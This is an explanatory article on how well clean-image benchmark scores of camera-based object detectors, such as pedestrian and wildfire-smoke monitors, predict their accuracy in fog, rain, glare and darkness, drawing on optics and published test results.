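# Does benchmark accuracy in clean conditions predict the reliability of AI vision monitors in glare, haze, rain and darkness?

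## What does a vision monitor's benchmark accuracy measure?

A vision monitor is a camera connected to a trained model (a program fitted to many labelled example images) that watches for specified objects or events and raises an alarm or triggers an action when it finds one. In cars, such monitors detect pedestrians and other vehicles and can apply the brakes. Security firms use them to detect intruders at fences and loading yards, and road agencies use them to count traffic. Wildfire agencies mount them on hilltops to look for smoke. One of the largest smoke networks, ALERTCalifornia, has nearly 1,300 cameras and produces more than 7 million images a day, according to *The first five minutes*, an article for Microsoft (Mori, 2026).

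Buyers and developers usually compare vision monitors by their accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test images with the right answers attached. Most of those images are clear and well lit. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) points out that clear daytime scenes dominate the large public driving datasets. A monitor's clean accuracy is its accuracy on such images. In use, the camera also has to work in degraded conditions, which include glare, haze, fog, rain, snow, dust, darkness, and a dirty or faulty lens. Benchmark accuracy measures less than most people assume, and how far it carries over to those conditions depends partly on what it measures, as well as on the optics and the model.

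### From image to alarm

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, examined each step from image to alarm for two small public detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, which can run on cheap, low-power hardware. For each image, the detector produces a list of boxes, each with a label ("fire" or "smoke") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A clean-up step then deletes boxes that largely overlap a higher-scoring one. The remaining list can still include many low-confidence boxes, since Sandireddy kept every box that scored at least 0.001, up to a hundred per image.

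The monitor cannot report all of these boxes, so its operator or manufacturer sets an operating threshold, the confidence score above which it reports a detection. Common thresholds are 0.25 and 0.5. Finally, the monitor uses the boxes to make a decision about the whole image. The standard rule is to raise an alarm if any box scores above the threshold.

Detector scores are often badly calibrated, meaning that the confidence they give does not match how often the detector is right, and the same score can mean different things in different models. Sandireddy therefore warns against reading a score of 0.5 as "right half the time".

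Lowering the threshold catches more real objects but also produces more false alarms. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) observes that, for a car, a false alarm may mean an unnecessary slowdown, while a missed pedestrian may mean a collision. Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms because they leave no trace at the time.

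### Recall, precision and mAP50

Suppose a set of test images contains four pedestrians and a detector draws five boxes. To mark its work, the tester compares each box with the boxes that human annotators drew. A box counts as correct if its overlap with a true box, divided by the combined area of the two, is at least 0.5. Each pedestrian can match only one box, so a duplicate counts as an error. The results, from the highest score to the lowest, might look like this:

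| Confidence score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Recall is the share of real objects that the monitor detects, the miss rate is the share it misses, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Suppose an image shows four pedestrians and the monitor draws five candidate boxes, each with a confidence score. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, it reports three boxes, two of them correct, so recall and the miss rate are both 50% and precision is 67%. With a threshold of 0.25, it reports all five boxes, three of them correct, so the miss rate falls to 25% and precision falls to 60%. The monitor drew no box for the fourth pedestrian, so it misses that pedestrian at any threshold.

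Benchmarks compress the whole table into a single figure, average precision (AP). The usual formula, which *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives, is

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision at the n-th threshold. Each gain in recall counts in proportion to the precision at that point. In the example recall rises three times, by 0.25 each time, at precisions of 1, 1 and 0.75, so AP is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.19, or about 0.69. Averaging AP over all the classes of object gives mean average precision, and the name mAP50 records that the overlap test was 0.5.

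The AP sum covers every threshold, but a deployed monitor uses only one. If all five scores in the table were halved, AP would stay at 0.69 because the boxes would keep their order. But at a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would report nothing and miss all four pedestrians. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) lists among AP's weaknesses that it takes no account of the size of the scores and does not indicate which threshold to use. In *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020), a later paper from the same group, Oksuz, Cam and colleagues constructed three sets of detections with identical AP but quite different faults.

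Real detectors with similar accuracy scores on clean images can also make very different errors. When Mahin and colleagues tested five models on clear daytime road scenes, YOLOv8n and an older design, Faster R-CNN, scored almost the same on cars, with mAP50 of 0.776 and 0.756. YOLOv8n found 70% of the cars, and 82% of its detections were correct. Faster R-CNN found 81% of the cars, but more than half of its detections were false.

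Sandireddy's two fire detectors were closer in type and had mAP50 scores of 0.746 and 0.771. At a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. At 0.25, they missed 4.3% and 2.3%. None of these four miss rates can be calculated from the mAP50 scores. An mAP50 of about 0.75 does not mean that a detector misses a quarter of fires, because a slightly misplaced box or a missed second plume in the same image lowers mAP50 even though the alarm still goes off. The benchmark score can therefore make a fire alarm look worse or better than it is.

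Setting a threshold can change how two models rank, even on clean images. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), the model with the highest mAP produced more false detections than another model at a threshold of 0.05 and scored lower on a measure that combines precision and recall.

### False alarms per day

Testers report false alarms as a share of images, which tends to look tiny. A camera that takes one image a second takes 86,400 a day, so a false alarm on 0.01% of them means about 8.6 false alarms a day. With the standard rule, Sandireddy's detectors raised false alarms on 0.7% to 2.9% of the images without fire or smoke, depending on model and threshold. At one image a second, even the lowest rate would produce about 600 false alarms a day.

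That calculation overstates the number of false alarms staff would see, for two reasons. The fire-free pictures in that test set often show scenes that resemble fire or smoke, so ordinary footage should cause fewer false alarms. Consecutive frames also look alike, so one bank of cloud can set off a run of alarms, which software can merge into a single notification. Even so, a false alarm rate of 0.01% on ALERTCalifornia's 7 million daily images would mean 700 false alarms a day. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California* quotes an official of CAL FIRE, the state fire agency, as saying that the system alerted it to 3,600 fires in 2025. That is about ten a day, or one for every seventy of those hypothetical false alarms.

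This is why people usually check a smoke detector's alerts before anyone sends a fire engine, and their time is part of the system's cost. In one Arizona case described in the Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* (2026), analysts checked that the object on the screen was not cloud or dust before they called the forest service and the power company.

Test sets also contain a far higher share of fires than a monitor would see in use. FIgLib, a public library of wildfire images from fixed cameras in Southern California, has smoke in roughly half its pictures. Dewangan, Pande and colleagues, who prepared the library for training detectors, acknowledge in *FIgLib & SmokeyNet* (2021) that real smoke is much rarer and that a model trained on this balance may give more false alarms in use. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, suffers most when fires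 are rarer. If a monitor's error rates per image stay the same while fires become a thousand times rarer, nearly all its alarms will be false.

Small test sets also can't show precisely how often a monitor will raise false alarms. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models on 112 frames with smoke and 112 without. Working from single frames, the models detected between 51% and 64% of the smoke and raised false alarms on 0 to 2.4% of the smoke-free frames. A model with no false alarms on about a hundred smoke-free frames could still raise one a week or a hundred a day in use.

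The same monitor can score very differently on different tests. In *Preliminary Results from a Wildfire Detection System Using Deep Learning*, Govil, Welch and colleagues (2020) reported that an early smoke monitor was 99.67% accurate on small square segments of images and 91% accurate on 250 full images they had picked to be difficult. Part of that drop occurs because the system divides each image into many squares, and a false detection in any one of them makes it misclassify a smoke-free image. They then ran the monitor on 65 live cameras for nine days in October 2019. It sent 494 notifications, of which 103 (21%) showed smoke from real fires.

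The monitor averaged 43 false alarms a day across the network, or 0.66 per camera. Govil and colleagues compare this with a commercial system in Alberta that began at more than 300 a day and fell to between 10 and 30 after tuning, and by that standard the monitor did well. But the nine-day trial produced no count of missed fires, as Dewangan and colleagues note, so the monitor's recall in the field is unknown.

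### What a held-out test set can support

The usual way to test a model is to collect a pool of labelled images, set some aside at random, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the held-out images. Because these are a random sample of the pool, the model's accuracy on them is a fair estimate of its accuracy on further images drawn from that pool. It does not estimate accuracy on images from outside the pool, however many are held out, just as polling more people in one city does not measure opinion in another.

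Researchers call images "in-distribution" if they are of the same kind as the training data and "out-of-distribution" if they are not. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained and tested on and the images it processes in use. Fog causes one for a monitor trained only on images from clear days, and a new camera, a different region or a change of season can also cause one.

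Before training their detector, Dewangan and colleagues removed 19 night fires and 10 fires with black-and-white images from FIgLib to avoid out-of-distribution sequences. Some images with glare and haze remained. This was a sensible way to build a first daytime detector, and the 83.5% accuracy they reported is a fair figure for daytime colour images from those cameras, but it doesn't measure accuracy at night. Similarly, the clear-weather scores in Mahin and colleagues' road test came from held-out images of the same kind as the training set, and the same five detectors lost half or more of their mAP50 on night scenes from a different dataset.

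A random split can overstate accuracy even for the conditions the data covers. Cameras that take a picture every minute produce long runs of near-identical frames, and a random draw will put one frame in the training set and its neighbour in the test set. The model can then score well by recognising a particular hillside on a particular afternoon. Dewangan and colleagues avoided this by splitting their data by fire, so that no fire appeared in both sets. They suspect that the 91% from Govil and colleagues is too high because its test images came from the same fires as the training images, with a gap of only ten minutes.

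A model's accuracy can fall even on new images of the same kind as the benchmark's. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original method as closely as they could. They added no fog to the images, yet accuracy fell by 11% to 14% across a broad range of models. They attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

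### Three meanings of "predicts"

Every ImageNet model scored lower on the new pictures, but improvements on the old test set went along with even larger improvements on the new one. The old scores therefore predicted the models' ranking well but overstated their accuracy. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, claims more generally that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, while absolute accuracy figures do not.

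Whether clean accuracy predicts reliability in degraded conditions is therefore three separate questions. The first is about level, such as what recall will be in fog if it is 95% on clear days. The second is about ranking, or whether the monitor with the best clean score among several will also do best in fog. The third is about a guarantee, or whether the buyer can count on some minimum, such as the monitor missing no more than 10% of pedestrians in fog.

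Clean accuracy can predict which of two monitors will do better in bad conditions without predicting how accurate either will be, and the reverse can also happen. If monitor A finds 95% of pedestrians on clear days and monitor B finds 90%, but in fog they find 60% and 50%, a buyer who chose A for its clean score chose correctly but was badly wrong if they planned for 95% in fog. If two monitors are instead half a point apart on clear images and both lose about ten points in rain, their accuracy in rain is easy to forecast, but predicting which will do better is close to guessing.

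A guarantee requires more than a ranking of monitors or a forecast of their average performance. The best monitor may still miss too much, and a monitor that performs as forecast on average may still do badly at some sites or on some nights. Sandireddy's work on fire alarms is a small example that doesn't involve weather. He used labelled images to choose thresholds that would keep the overall miss rate below 5%, and on average they did. But both detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed smoke and no flames, which was offset by a lower miss rate on the easier images with visible fire. Those misses matter because faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire. A limit that holds for a mixture of images may not hold for each kind, so later attempts at a guarantee set the threshold separately for fog, rain or night.

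## What do glare, haze, rain and darkness do to a camera image?

A camera measures how much light reaches each pixel during an exposure. A vision monitor detects a pedestrian or a plume of smoke from differences between pixels. Bad weather and poor light shrink these differences, add noise to them or hide them. The severity depends on factors such as the distance to the object, the size of the water drops and the length of the exposure, and a benchmark score from clean conditions doesn't measure any of these.

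### Fog and haze

Fog consists of water droplets, mostly between 1 and 20 thousandths of a millimetre across. They deflect part of the light travelling from an object to the camera, so less of it arrives. They also scatter daylight from other directions into the lens, which adds a pale veil called airlight. The Koschmieder model, the standard description of fog in computer vision, combines the two effects:

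I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, J is the brightness it would record in clear air, and A is the brightness of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that gets through. It falls exponentially with distance d, and faster in thick fog, where β is larger.

Weather services describe fog by its visibility, the distance over which it reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. The official definition of fog is visibility below one kilometre (*Light Transmission in Fog*, 2019). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, β is roughly 3 divided by the visibility. At 200 m visibility, β is 0.015 per metre. The transmission from an object 100 m away is then exp(−1.5), so the object keeps about 22% of its contrast.

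Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a wall. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the coat has a value of 40, the wall 140 and the fog 220. At 200 m visibility, the camera would record these values:

| Distance | Contrast kept | Coat | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 40 | 140 | 100 |
| 50 m | 47% | 135 | 182 | 47 |
| 100 m | 22% | 180 | 202 | 22 |
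| 200 m | 5% | 211 | 216 | 5 |
| 300 m | 1% | 218 | 219 | 1 |

A monitor could work well at 50 m and be useless at 200 m in the same fog, so an accuracy figure for fog means little unless the visibility and distances are also reported. The same equation describes haze, with a smaller β. If haze cuts visibility to 10 km, a security camera pointed at a fence 50 m away loses less than 2% of the contrast, while a hilltop camera used to detect smoke on a ridge 10 km away loses 95%.

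In *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*, Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019) measured the effect in a 30-metre fog chamber run by Cerema, a French public research body. They moved three panels, which reflected 5%, 50% and 90% of the light, away from a car with its headlights on. In denser fog the 90% panel looked darker, the 5% panel looked brighter and the 50% panel hardly changed. This matches the equation, in which fog shifts every brightness towards that of the fog itself.

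The model is less reliable at night because it usually treats the fog's brightness as uniform across the image. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) cautions that this generally holds only by day. In the dark, the light scattered by the fog comes from lamps and is brightest around them. When Bijelic and colleagues added an oncoming car with its high beams on, the scattered light hid objects close to that car, even though the fog was thinner than in their test without the car. Researchers also use the model to add artificial fog to clear pictures, as in *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026).

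### Darkness

Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count typically varies by about √N from one exposure to the next, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N, or √N. A table in O'Connell's astronomy lecture notes gives a ratio of 100 for 10,000 photons and 10 for 100 photons. At 10,000 photons, the noise is 1% of the signal, and a coat 5% darker than the wall behind it stands out. At 100 photons, the noise is 10%, and the difference between coat and wall is too small to detect from single pixels.

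Better electronics cannot remove this noise, because it comes from the light. Brightening a dark image afterwards doesn't help either, since it multiplies signal and noise equally. Sensors also add some noise of their own, which matters most when there are few photons.

The camera can collect more photons by keeping its shutter open longer, but then anything that moves blurs. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 cm during an exposure of a thousandth of a second. With a hundredth of the light, the camera would need a tenth of a second to collect as many photons, and the car would travel 1.4 m. A wider lens opening also admits more light, but it narrows the range of distances in focus. Long exposures suit a fixed camera watching a slow plume of smoke much better than a camera on a moving car.

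Many cameras switch to a black-and-white night mode, and some light the scene with infrared lamps. This can help on clear nights, but *Evaluation of Commercial Forward-Looking Infrared Driver Assistance Technology* (Naddaf Shargh, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found an ordinary camera's night mode ineffective in severe weather. The finding comes from more than 1,000 miles of driving in California with one ordinary camera and two thermal cameras side by side. Night mode also produces images unlike the daytime colour pictures that most models are trained on.

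### Glare

Each pixel can hold only a limited electric charge. Once a pixel is full, or saturated, extra light does not change its recorded value, so everything bright enough to saturate it appears as the same white. A sensor's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and faintest light it can record in one exposure. A scene with a low sun and a pedestrian in shadow can easily exceed that range.

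A camera can shorten its exposure to keep bright areas from saturating, but this makes dark areas noisier. If each pixel would have received 1,600 photons from a shaded pedestrian, cutting the exposure to a sixteenth leaves 100, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 40 to 10. Many cameras instead combine a short and a long exposure, which extends the dynamic range, though moving objects may shift between the two.

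Strong light also bounces between the glass surfaces of the lens and scatters off dust and scratches. Some of it lands far from the image of the lamp or sun and forms a veil. Unlike airlight, this veil affects near and distant objects alike. It leaves the difference between coat and wall unchanged, but it adds photon noise and brings bright areas closer to saturation. Reflections can also form bright spots where the scene has no object. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) groups lens flare with fog because both change brightness and contrast without distorting shapes.

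Naddaf Shargh and colleagues had people label every vehicle they could make out in frames from an ordinary camera and two thermal cameras. On clear days, the labellers found 1,255 vehicles in the ordinary camera's frames and 1,410 and 1,436 in the thermal cameras' frames. The researchers suspect that direct sunlight contributed to the gap. On clear nights, when oncoming headlights dazzled the ordinary camera, the labellers found 1,451 vehicles in its frames and 4,009 and 3,277 in the thermal cameras' frames. The team picked frames at random, so chance could explain part of the daytime gap, but it is unlikely to explain the much larger night gap.

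### Rain

Rain in the air degrades an image less than most people would expect. A raindrop one millimetre across contains as much water as a million fog droplets a hundredth of a millimetre across, but the droplets together block about a hundred times as much light. Falling drops also blur into thin streaks during an exposure, and the streaks appear in different places in the next frame.

*Quadsight® Vision System in Adverse Weather* (Duthon, Edelstein and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a commercial system with ordinary and thermal cameras in Cerema's rain and fog chamber. Rain reached 120 mm an hour, the peak of a violent European storm. The ordinary cameras kept most of their contrast in rain but lost much of it in fog with visibility below 50 m. For *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation in harsh weather conditions?*, Mehra, Riffard and colleagues repeatedly photographed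 one person and one car in the same chamber. A YOLOv8 detector found both targets in all 125 of the ordinary camera's rain pictures, but only 103 of 174 targets in its fog pictures. The view improved when the researchers switched to heavier rain with fewer, larger drops.

These targets were at most about 30 m away, and heavy rain removes far more contrast over several hundred metres. The chamber also has a dry observation post for equipment, so a test there can leave out water on the lens, which is often the worse problem outdoors. A drop on the lens or its cover bends light and distorts or blurs the scene behind it. It can stay in place for many frames, so software that removes moving streaks by comparing frames won't remove it. In the Californian tests, fog and humidity left droplets on the outside cameras, and at night they spread the light of oncoming headlights further.

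A wet road reflects light more like a mirror, so it can show a second, upside-down set of headlights or hide a painted line under the reflection of the sky. The camera may record the scene accurately, but the monitor still has to distinguish reflected objects from real ones, and its training data may include few examples.

### Dirt, focus and compression

Mud, salt, insects and spider webs sit too close to the lens to be in focus, so a speck appears as a soft dark or pale patch much larger than itself, and a thin film lowers contrast across the whole picture. Condensation inside the housing has a similar effect, and wipers can't reach it. A knock or a change of temperature can also put the lens out of focus. Defocus spreads the light from each point over neighbouring pixels and removes fine detail first, so a distant pedestrian disappears long before a nearby truck.

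Compression can damage the image after the sensor captures it. Most networked cameras compress their video to save bandwidth, partly by discarding faint detail and reusing parts of earlier frames where little seems to have changed. Rain and night-time noise change every frame, leaving the encoder less data for the rest of the scene. Heavy compression can erase faint, slowly changing detail, such as a thin plume of smoke. The operator can avoid this loss by running the model inside the camera or paying for a higher data rate.

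### Lost information and unfamiliar appearance

A monitor can fail on a degraded image because information about an object never reached the sensor, or because the model has not learned to use the information in the form it takes there. Training can teach a model to recognize an object despite an unfamiliar appearance, but no model can reliably detect an object if the images with and without it differ by less than the noise.

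Given the fog's brightness and the transmission, defogging software can calculate the clear image by rearranging the Koschmieder equation. At 200 m in the earlier example, it multiplies the difference of 5 between coat and wall by 20, which restores the original 100 but also multiplies the noise by 20. At much greater distances, the difference falls below one step on the brightness scale, and rounding can erase it. Neural networks can also learn to clean up foggy images, as in *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026), which used matching clear and foggy pictures. However, they can fill gaps with plausible detail, so a pedestrian in the cleaned-up image may not be real.

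The loss is usually gradual. Suppose each pixel would receive 8,000 photons from a pedestrian in clear air, and 10,000 from either the background in clear air or fog thick enough to hide everything. If the fog transmits 5% of the scene's light, the pedestrian's pixels receive 9,900 photons (400 from the pedestrian and 9,500 from the fog), only 100 fewer than the background's. The photon noise is also about 100, so a single pixel provides almost no evidence of the pedestrian. Averaging over 100 pixels cuts the noise to 10, which makes the pedestrian detectable. Large objects therefore remain detectable in fog and darkness better than small ones, and several frames of a still scene contain more information than one.

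Mehra and colleagues took a detector trained on ordinary colour photographs and ran it on fog images from a short-wave infrared camera. It found 78 of 174 targets. After they clipped the extreme pixel values and stretched the remaining contrast, the same detector found 110. The processing made the images look more like the detector's training photographs but added no information about the scene, so the original images already contained information that the detector could not use.

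Training can achieve something similar. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) trained detectors on artificial fog before real fog. The best detector scored 0.0117 higher in mean average precision than one trained on real fog alone. This small gain came only after they adjusted how fast the detectors learned from the real images. With the standard setting, the artificial fog made results worse.

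A rough way to separate the two causes is to check whether a person can find the object in the same image. In the Californian daytime fog, labellers found 83 pedestrians in the ordinary camera's frames and 82 in each thermal camera's. The ordinary camera's detector found only 3 of its 83, although the frames probably contained most of the information it needed. In fog at night, labellers found only 24 pedestrians in the ordinary frames, against 88 and 72 in the thermal ones, which suggests that the ordinary images had lost information. Fog can't explain all the detector's misses, however, because it found only 26% of vehicles even on clear days.

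This distinction affects what clean accuracy can predict. Lost information limits every model that uses the same camera, so it mainly lowers performance overall. The effect of unfamiliar appearance depends on each model's training, so it can change which model does best. Two models with equal scores on clear images may have been trained on very different amounts of foggy images.

### What other sensors register

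A sensor that measures something other than visible light may still capture information that an ordinary camera loses. Thermal cameras record the long-wave infrared radiation that people, animals and engines give off, so they need no lamp and headlights hardly dazzle them. In the daytime fog in California, detectors found 34 and 43 of 82 pedestrians with the two thermal cameras, about half at best, compared with 3 of 83 with the ordinary camera.

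*Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions*, co-authored by the cameras' maker, reports much better results at short range. With pedestrians 10 to 25 m away, the two cameras with the narrowest views allowed at least 90% detection down to a visibility of 13 or 14 m. In visible light, an object 25 m away in such fog would keep about 0.3% of its contrast. A camera with a very wide view never reached 90% detection. Below about 15 m visibility, the thermal contrast collapsed too. Duthon and colleagues, who also worked with a manufacturer, found that thermal contrast held up in fog with 20 m visibility but not with 10 m.

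Thermal cameras have trouble detecting objects close to the temperature of their surroundings. In both chamber studies, an electric car, which gives off less heat than one with a combustion engine, was harder to detect than a pedestrian. Ordinary glass blocks thermal radiation, so the camera cannot be mounted behind a windscreen. Thermal cameras also often have low resolution. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2025) estimate that they could make rural roads considerably safer for pedestrians if their resolution is high enough.

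The case for short-wave infrared is weaker. These cameras mostly record reflected light, at wavelengths somewhat longer than visible light. Very small particles scatter these wavelengths less than visible light, but large droplets scatter both about equally. In *Optical sensing during low visibility conditions*, Steinvall, Svedbrand and Svensson (2019) photographed targets up to 2 km away in natural weather and concluded that longer wavelengths get through haze and small-droplet fog better, with little difference in rain, snow or dense fog. *Light Transmission in Fog* reports that, at a visibility of 15 m, infrared was attenuated up to 1.5 times as much as visible light.

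Mehra and colleagues found that short-wave infrared cameras kept working for longer as fog thickened. But over the whole fog sequence, the YOLOv8 detector found 63% and 58% of targets with the two infrared cameras and 59% with the ordinary one. In rain, the ordinary camera did best. The researchers enhanced the contrast of only the infrared images, so the comparison somewhat favours infrared.

A gated camera reduces airlight by sending out a laser pulse and opening its shutter only when light from a chosen distance is due back, so most light scattered by nearer fog never enters the picture. In a fog chamber with 30 to 40 m visibility, Bijelic and colleagues could make out pedestrian dummies at the far end with a gated camera, but only reflective signs with an ordinary one. Oncoming high beams did not disturb the gated camera. Outdoors, Steinvall and colleagues got their best results in weak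 daylight from a gated camera, but full daylight overwhelmed its laser.

Fog and darkness barely affect radar, which uses radio waves much longer than a fog droplet is wide. According to Naddaf Shargh and colleagues, it has difficulty detecting small or non-metallic objects, and ice or dirt can block it. Many carmakers pair radar with a camera for automatic braking, although Tesla has moved to cameras alone. A combined system needs its own bad-weather tests because the camera's score on clear images covers only one of its sensors.

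## How much detection accuracy is lost in bad weather and at night?

Published losses range from almost nothing to more than half of a detector's accuracy, even for the same condition. Night usually causes the largest losses, while fog often seems to cause hardly any. Much of this variation comes from the choice of test images, so a reported loss is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers measured it.

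### Five detectors in four conditions

Mahin and colleagues tested detectors in conditions that their training images did not include. They trained five detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people, using 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a public collection of American dashcam footage. Then, without training the detectors further, they measured mAP50 on 3,563 other clear daytime BDD100K images and on 3,134 images from ACDC. ACDC is a public collection of road images recorded in Switzerland, with separate sets for fog, rain, snow and night.

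YOLOv8n, YOLOv8m and YOLO11m are fast detectors that locate and label objects in a single step. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. DETR uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The table gives each detector's mAP50 scores, with the change from the score in clear conditions in brackets.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
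|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.608 (+1%) | 0.425 (−29%) | 0.461 (−24%) | 0.256 (−58%) |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.669 (0%) | 0.505 (−25%) | 0.514 (−23%) | 0.316 (−53%) |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.688 (+1%) | 0.517 (−24%) | 0.516 (−24%) | 0.317 (−54%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.600 (+7%) | 0.452 (−19%) | 0.470 (−16%) | 0.278 (−50%) |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.271 (−3%) | 0.181 (−35%) | 0.211 (−24%) | 0.104 (−63%) |

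Every detector lost at least half its score at night, compared with 19% to 35% in rain and 16% to 24% in snow. Mahin and colleagues report fog losses of 0% to 3%, but they count any gain as a drop of zero, and Faster R-CNN scored 7% higher in fog than in clear weather. The detectors ranked in nearly the same order in every condition, but even the best scored only 0.317 at night.

### Losses by type of object

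These averages combine very different results for different objects. For YOLO11m, the detector with the best clear score, the changes were:

| Object | Clear mAP50 | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.831 | −1% | −6% | 0% | −22% |
| People | 0.639 | −10% | −24% | −10% | −35% |
| Buses | 0.623 | +11% | −52% | −58% | −78% |
| Trucks | 0.634 | +4% | −21% | −38% | −91% |

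Cars lost far less accuracy than buses and trucks, probably because the training data contained 139,549 cars but only 7,424 trucks and 2,732 buses. The detectors were therefore trained on many more examples of cars in different colours, in shadow and partly hidden. Mahin and colleagues suggest that cars hold up well because they are large and have a distinctive structure, but size doesn't explain the difference, since buses and trucks are larger.

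mAP50 gives each class equal weight, however rare it is. The night images contained 2,000 cars, 829 people, 57 buses and 22 trucks, so buses and trucks made up less than 3% of the objects but counted for half the score. Averaging YOLO11m's score over only cars and people reduces its measured loss at night from 54% to 27%.

Some of these counts are too small to give a reliable percentage. Each of the three YOLO detectors found 5 of the 22 trucks at night, a recall of 23%, but with so few trucks the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 43%. YOLO11m found 59% of trucks on clear days, so it almost certainly did worse on these night images, but the 91% figure is much less certain than it looks.

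A fall in mAP50 also doesn't show which kind of error has increased. At night, YOLO11m's recall for people fell from 55% to 36% while its precision stayed at about 75%, so the main change was that it missed more people. Faster R-CNN's score for cars fell by 25%, mostly because of false detections. It drew about one false box for every correct one on clear days and more than four at night. For a security firm, the first change would mean more missed intruders and the second would mean many more false alarms.

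### Weather or place?

Mahin and colleagues compared clear images from one country with degraded images from another. The images therefore also differ in their streets, vehicles and cameras, any of which could lower the score. The results for buses suggest that these other differences matter. Rain and snow cut YOLO11m's score for buses by more than half, but fog apparently raised it, even though fog removes contrast from distant objects. The fog images contained only 23 buses, so how those buses looked, along with chance, could easily outweigh the effect of the weather.

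Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded the Swiss collection, *ACDC*, with a GoPro camera while driving through towns and countryside and along highways. They kept only the parts of each recording where the fog, rain, snow or darkness was intense, so ACDC should produce larger accuracy losses than average bad weather. They mounted the camera in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so wet glass and reflections may contribute to the losses in those three conditions.

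The rain figures need particular caution because Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images, whereas the original ACDC release had 1,000, with public labels for 500. They also trained each detector only once, so differences of a few percent between detectors may be due to chance.

Paired images of the same places in clear and bad weather would help separate the effect of weather from that of place. Sakaridis and colleagues repeated each bad-conditions drive in clear weather and used GPS to pair the images. Researchers could test a detector trained in America on clear American images, clear Swiss images, and Swiss images in bad weather. The change in accuracy from the first set to the second would show the effect of place and camera, and the change from the second to the third that of weather.

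We can't tell how much accuracy YOLO11m lost to fog from its published score of 0.688 in Swiss fog without knowing how it would score on the same roads in clear weather. If it would score 0.80, fog lowered its score by 14%, even though the foggy score hardly differs from the American one. If it would score only 0.60, the foggy images must have been easier for some other reason.

Even these pairs are imperfect, because the cars and pedestrians had changed by the second drive. Good labels also take a long time to produce. ACDC's annotators, who marked the outline of every object and surface, spent an average of 3.3 hours on each image.

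In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) compare conditions within ACDC. They tested a large model that labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on, and used only clear Swiss images for its final training. Its score, which measures how well the labelled areas overlap with the true ones, was 78.6 on clear images, 78.7 in rain, 77.0 in snow and 57.8 at night. After training on images from the same country and camera, the model therefore scored almost as well in rain and snow as in clear conditions, but 26% lower at night. Pixel labelling is a different task from detection, and this model was larger than those Mahin and colleagues tested, but the result makes it likely that a good part of their losses in rain and snow came from the change of place.

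Weather alone can also greatly reduce detection accuracy. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) used simulated aerial images of one city in which only the weather changed. A DETR detector trained on clear images had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.68 on clear images. The score fell to 0.41, 0.31 and 0.15 on three test sets that mixed dust, rain, fog, snow and falling leaves. These are losses of 40% to 78%, although several of the effects could be strong at once.

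Ngu and colleagues also trained detectors on one kind of bad weather each. These scored 0.55 to 0.57 on the set where the clear-trained detector scored 0.31, so unfamiliarity with bad weather in general caused much of that detector's loss. On the hardest set, they scored only 0.31 or 0.32, which was better than the clear-trained detector but less than half the score in clear conditions.

### Why fog appears harmless

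Shapiro and colleagues also trained an object detector on ACDC images from all conditions, including clear weather. They measured its average precision with a stricter metric than mAP50, one that requires boxes to fit more tightly. The detector scored 32.3 in clear weather, 36.1 in rain, 47.0 in snow and 53.0 in fog, which taken literally would mean that fog improved detection by 64%.

When the researchers looked for the cause, they found that the clear images contained more small objects and more object types that are hard to detect. The foggy images contained fewer and larger objects, so the fog scores came from an easier test than the clear-weather scores.

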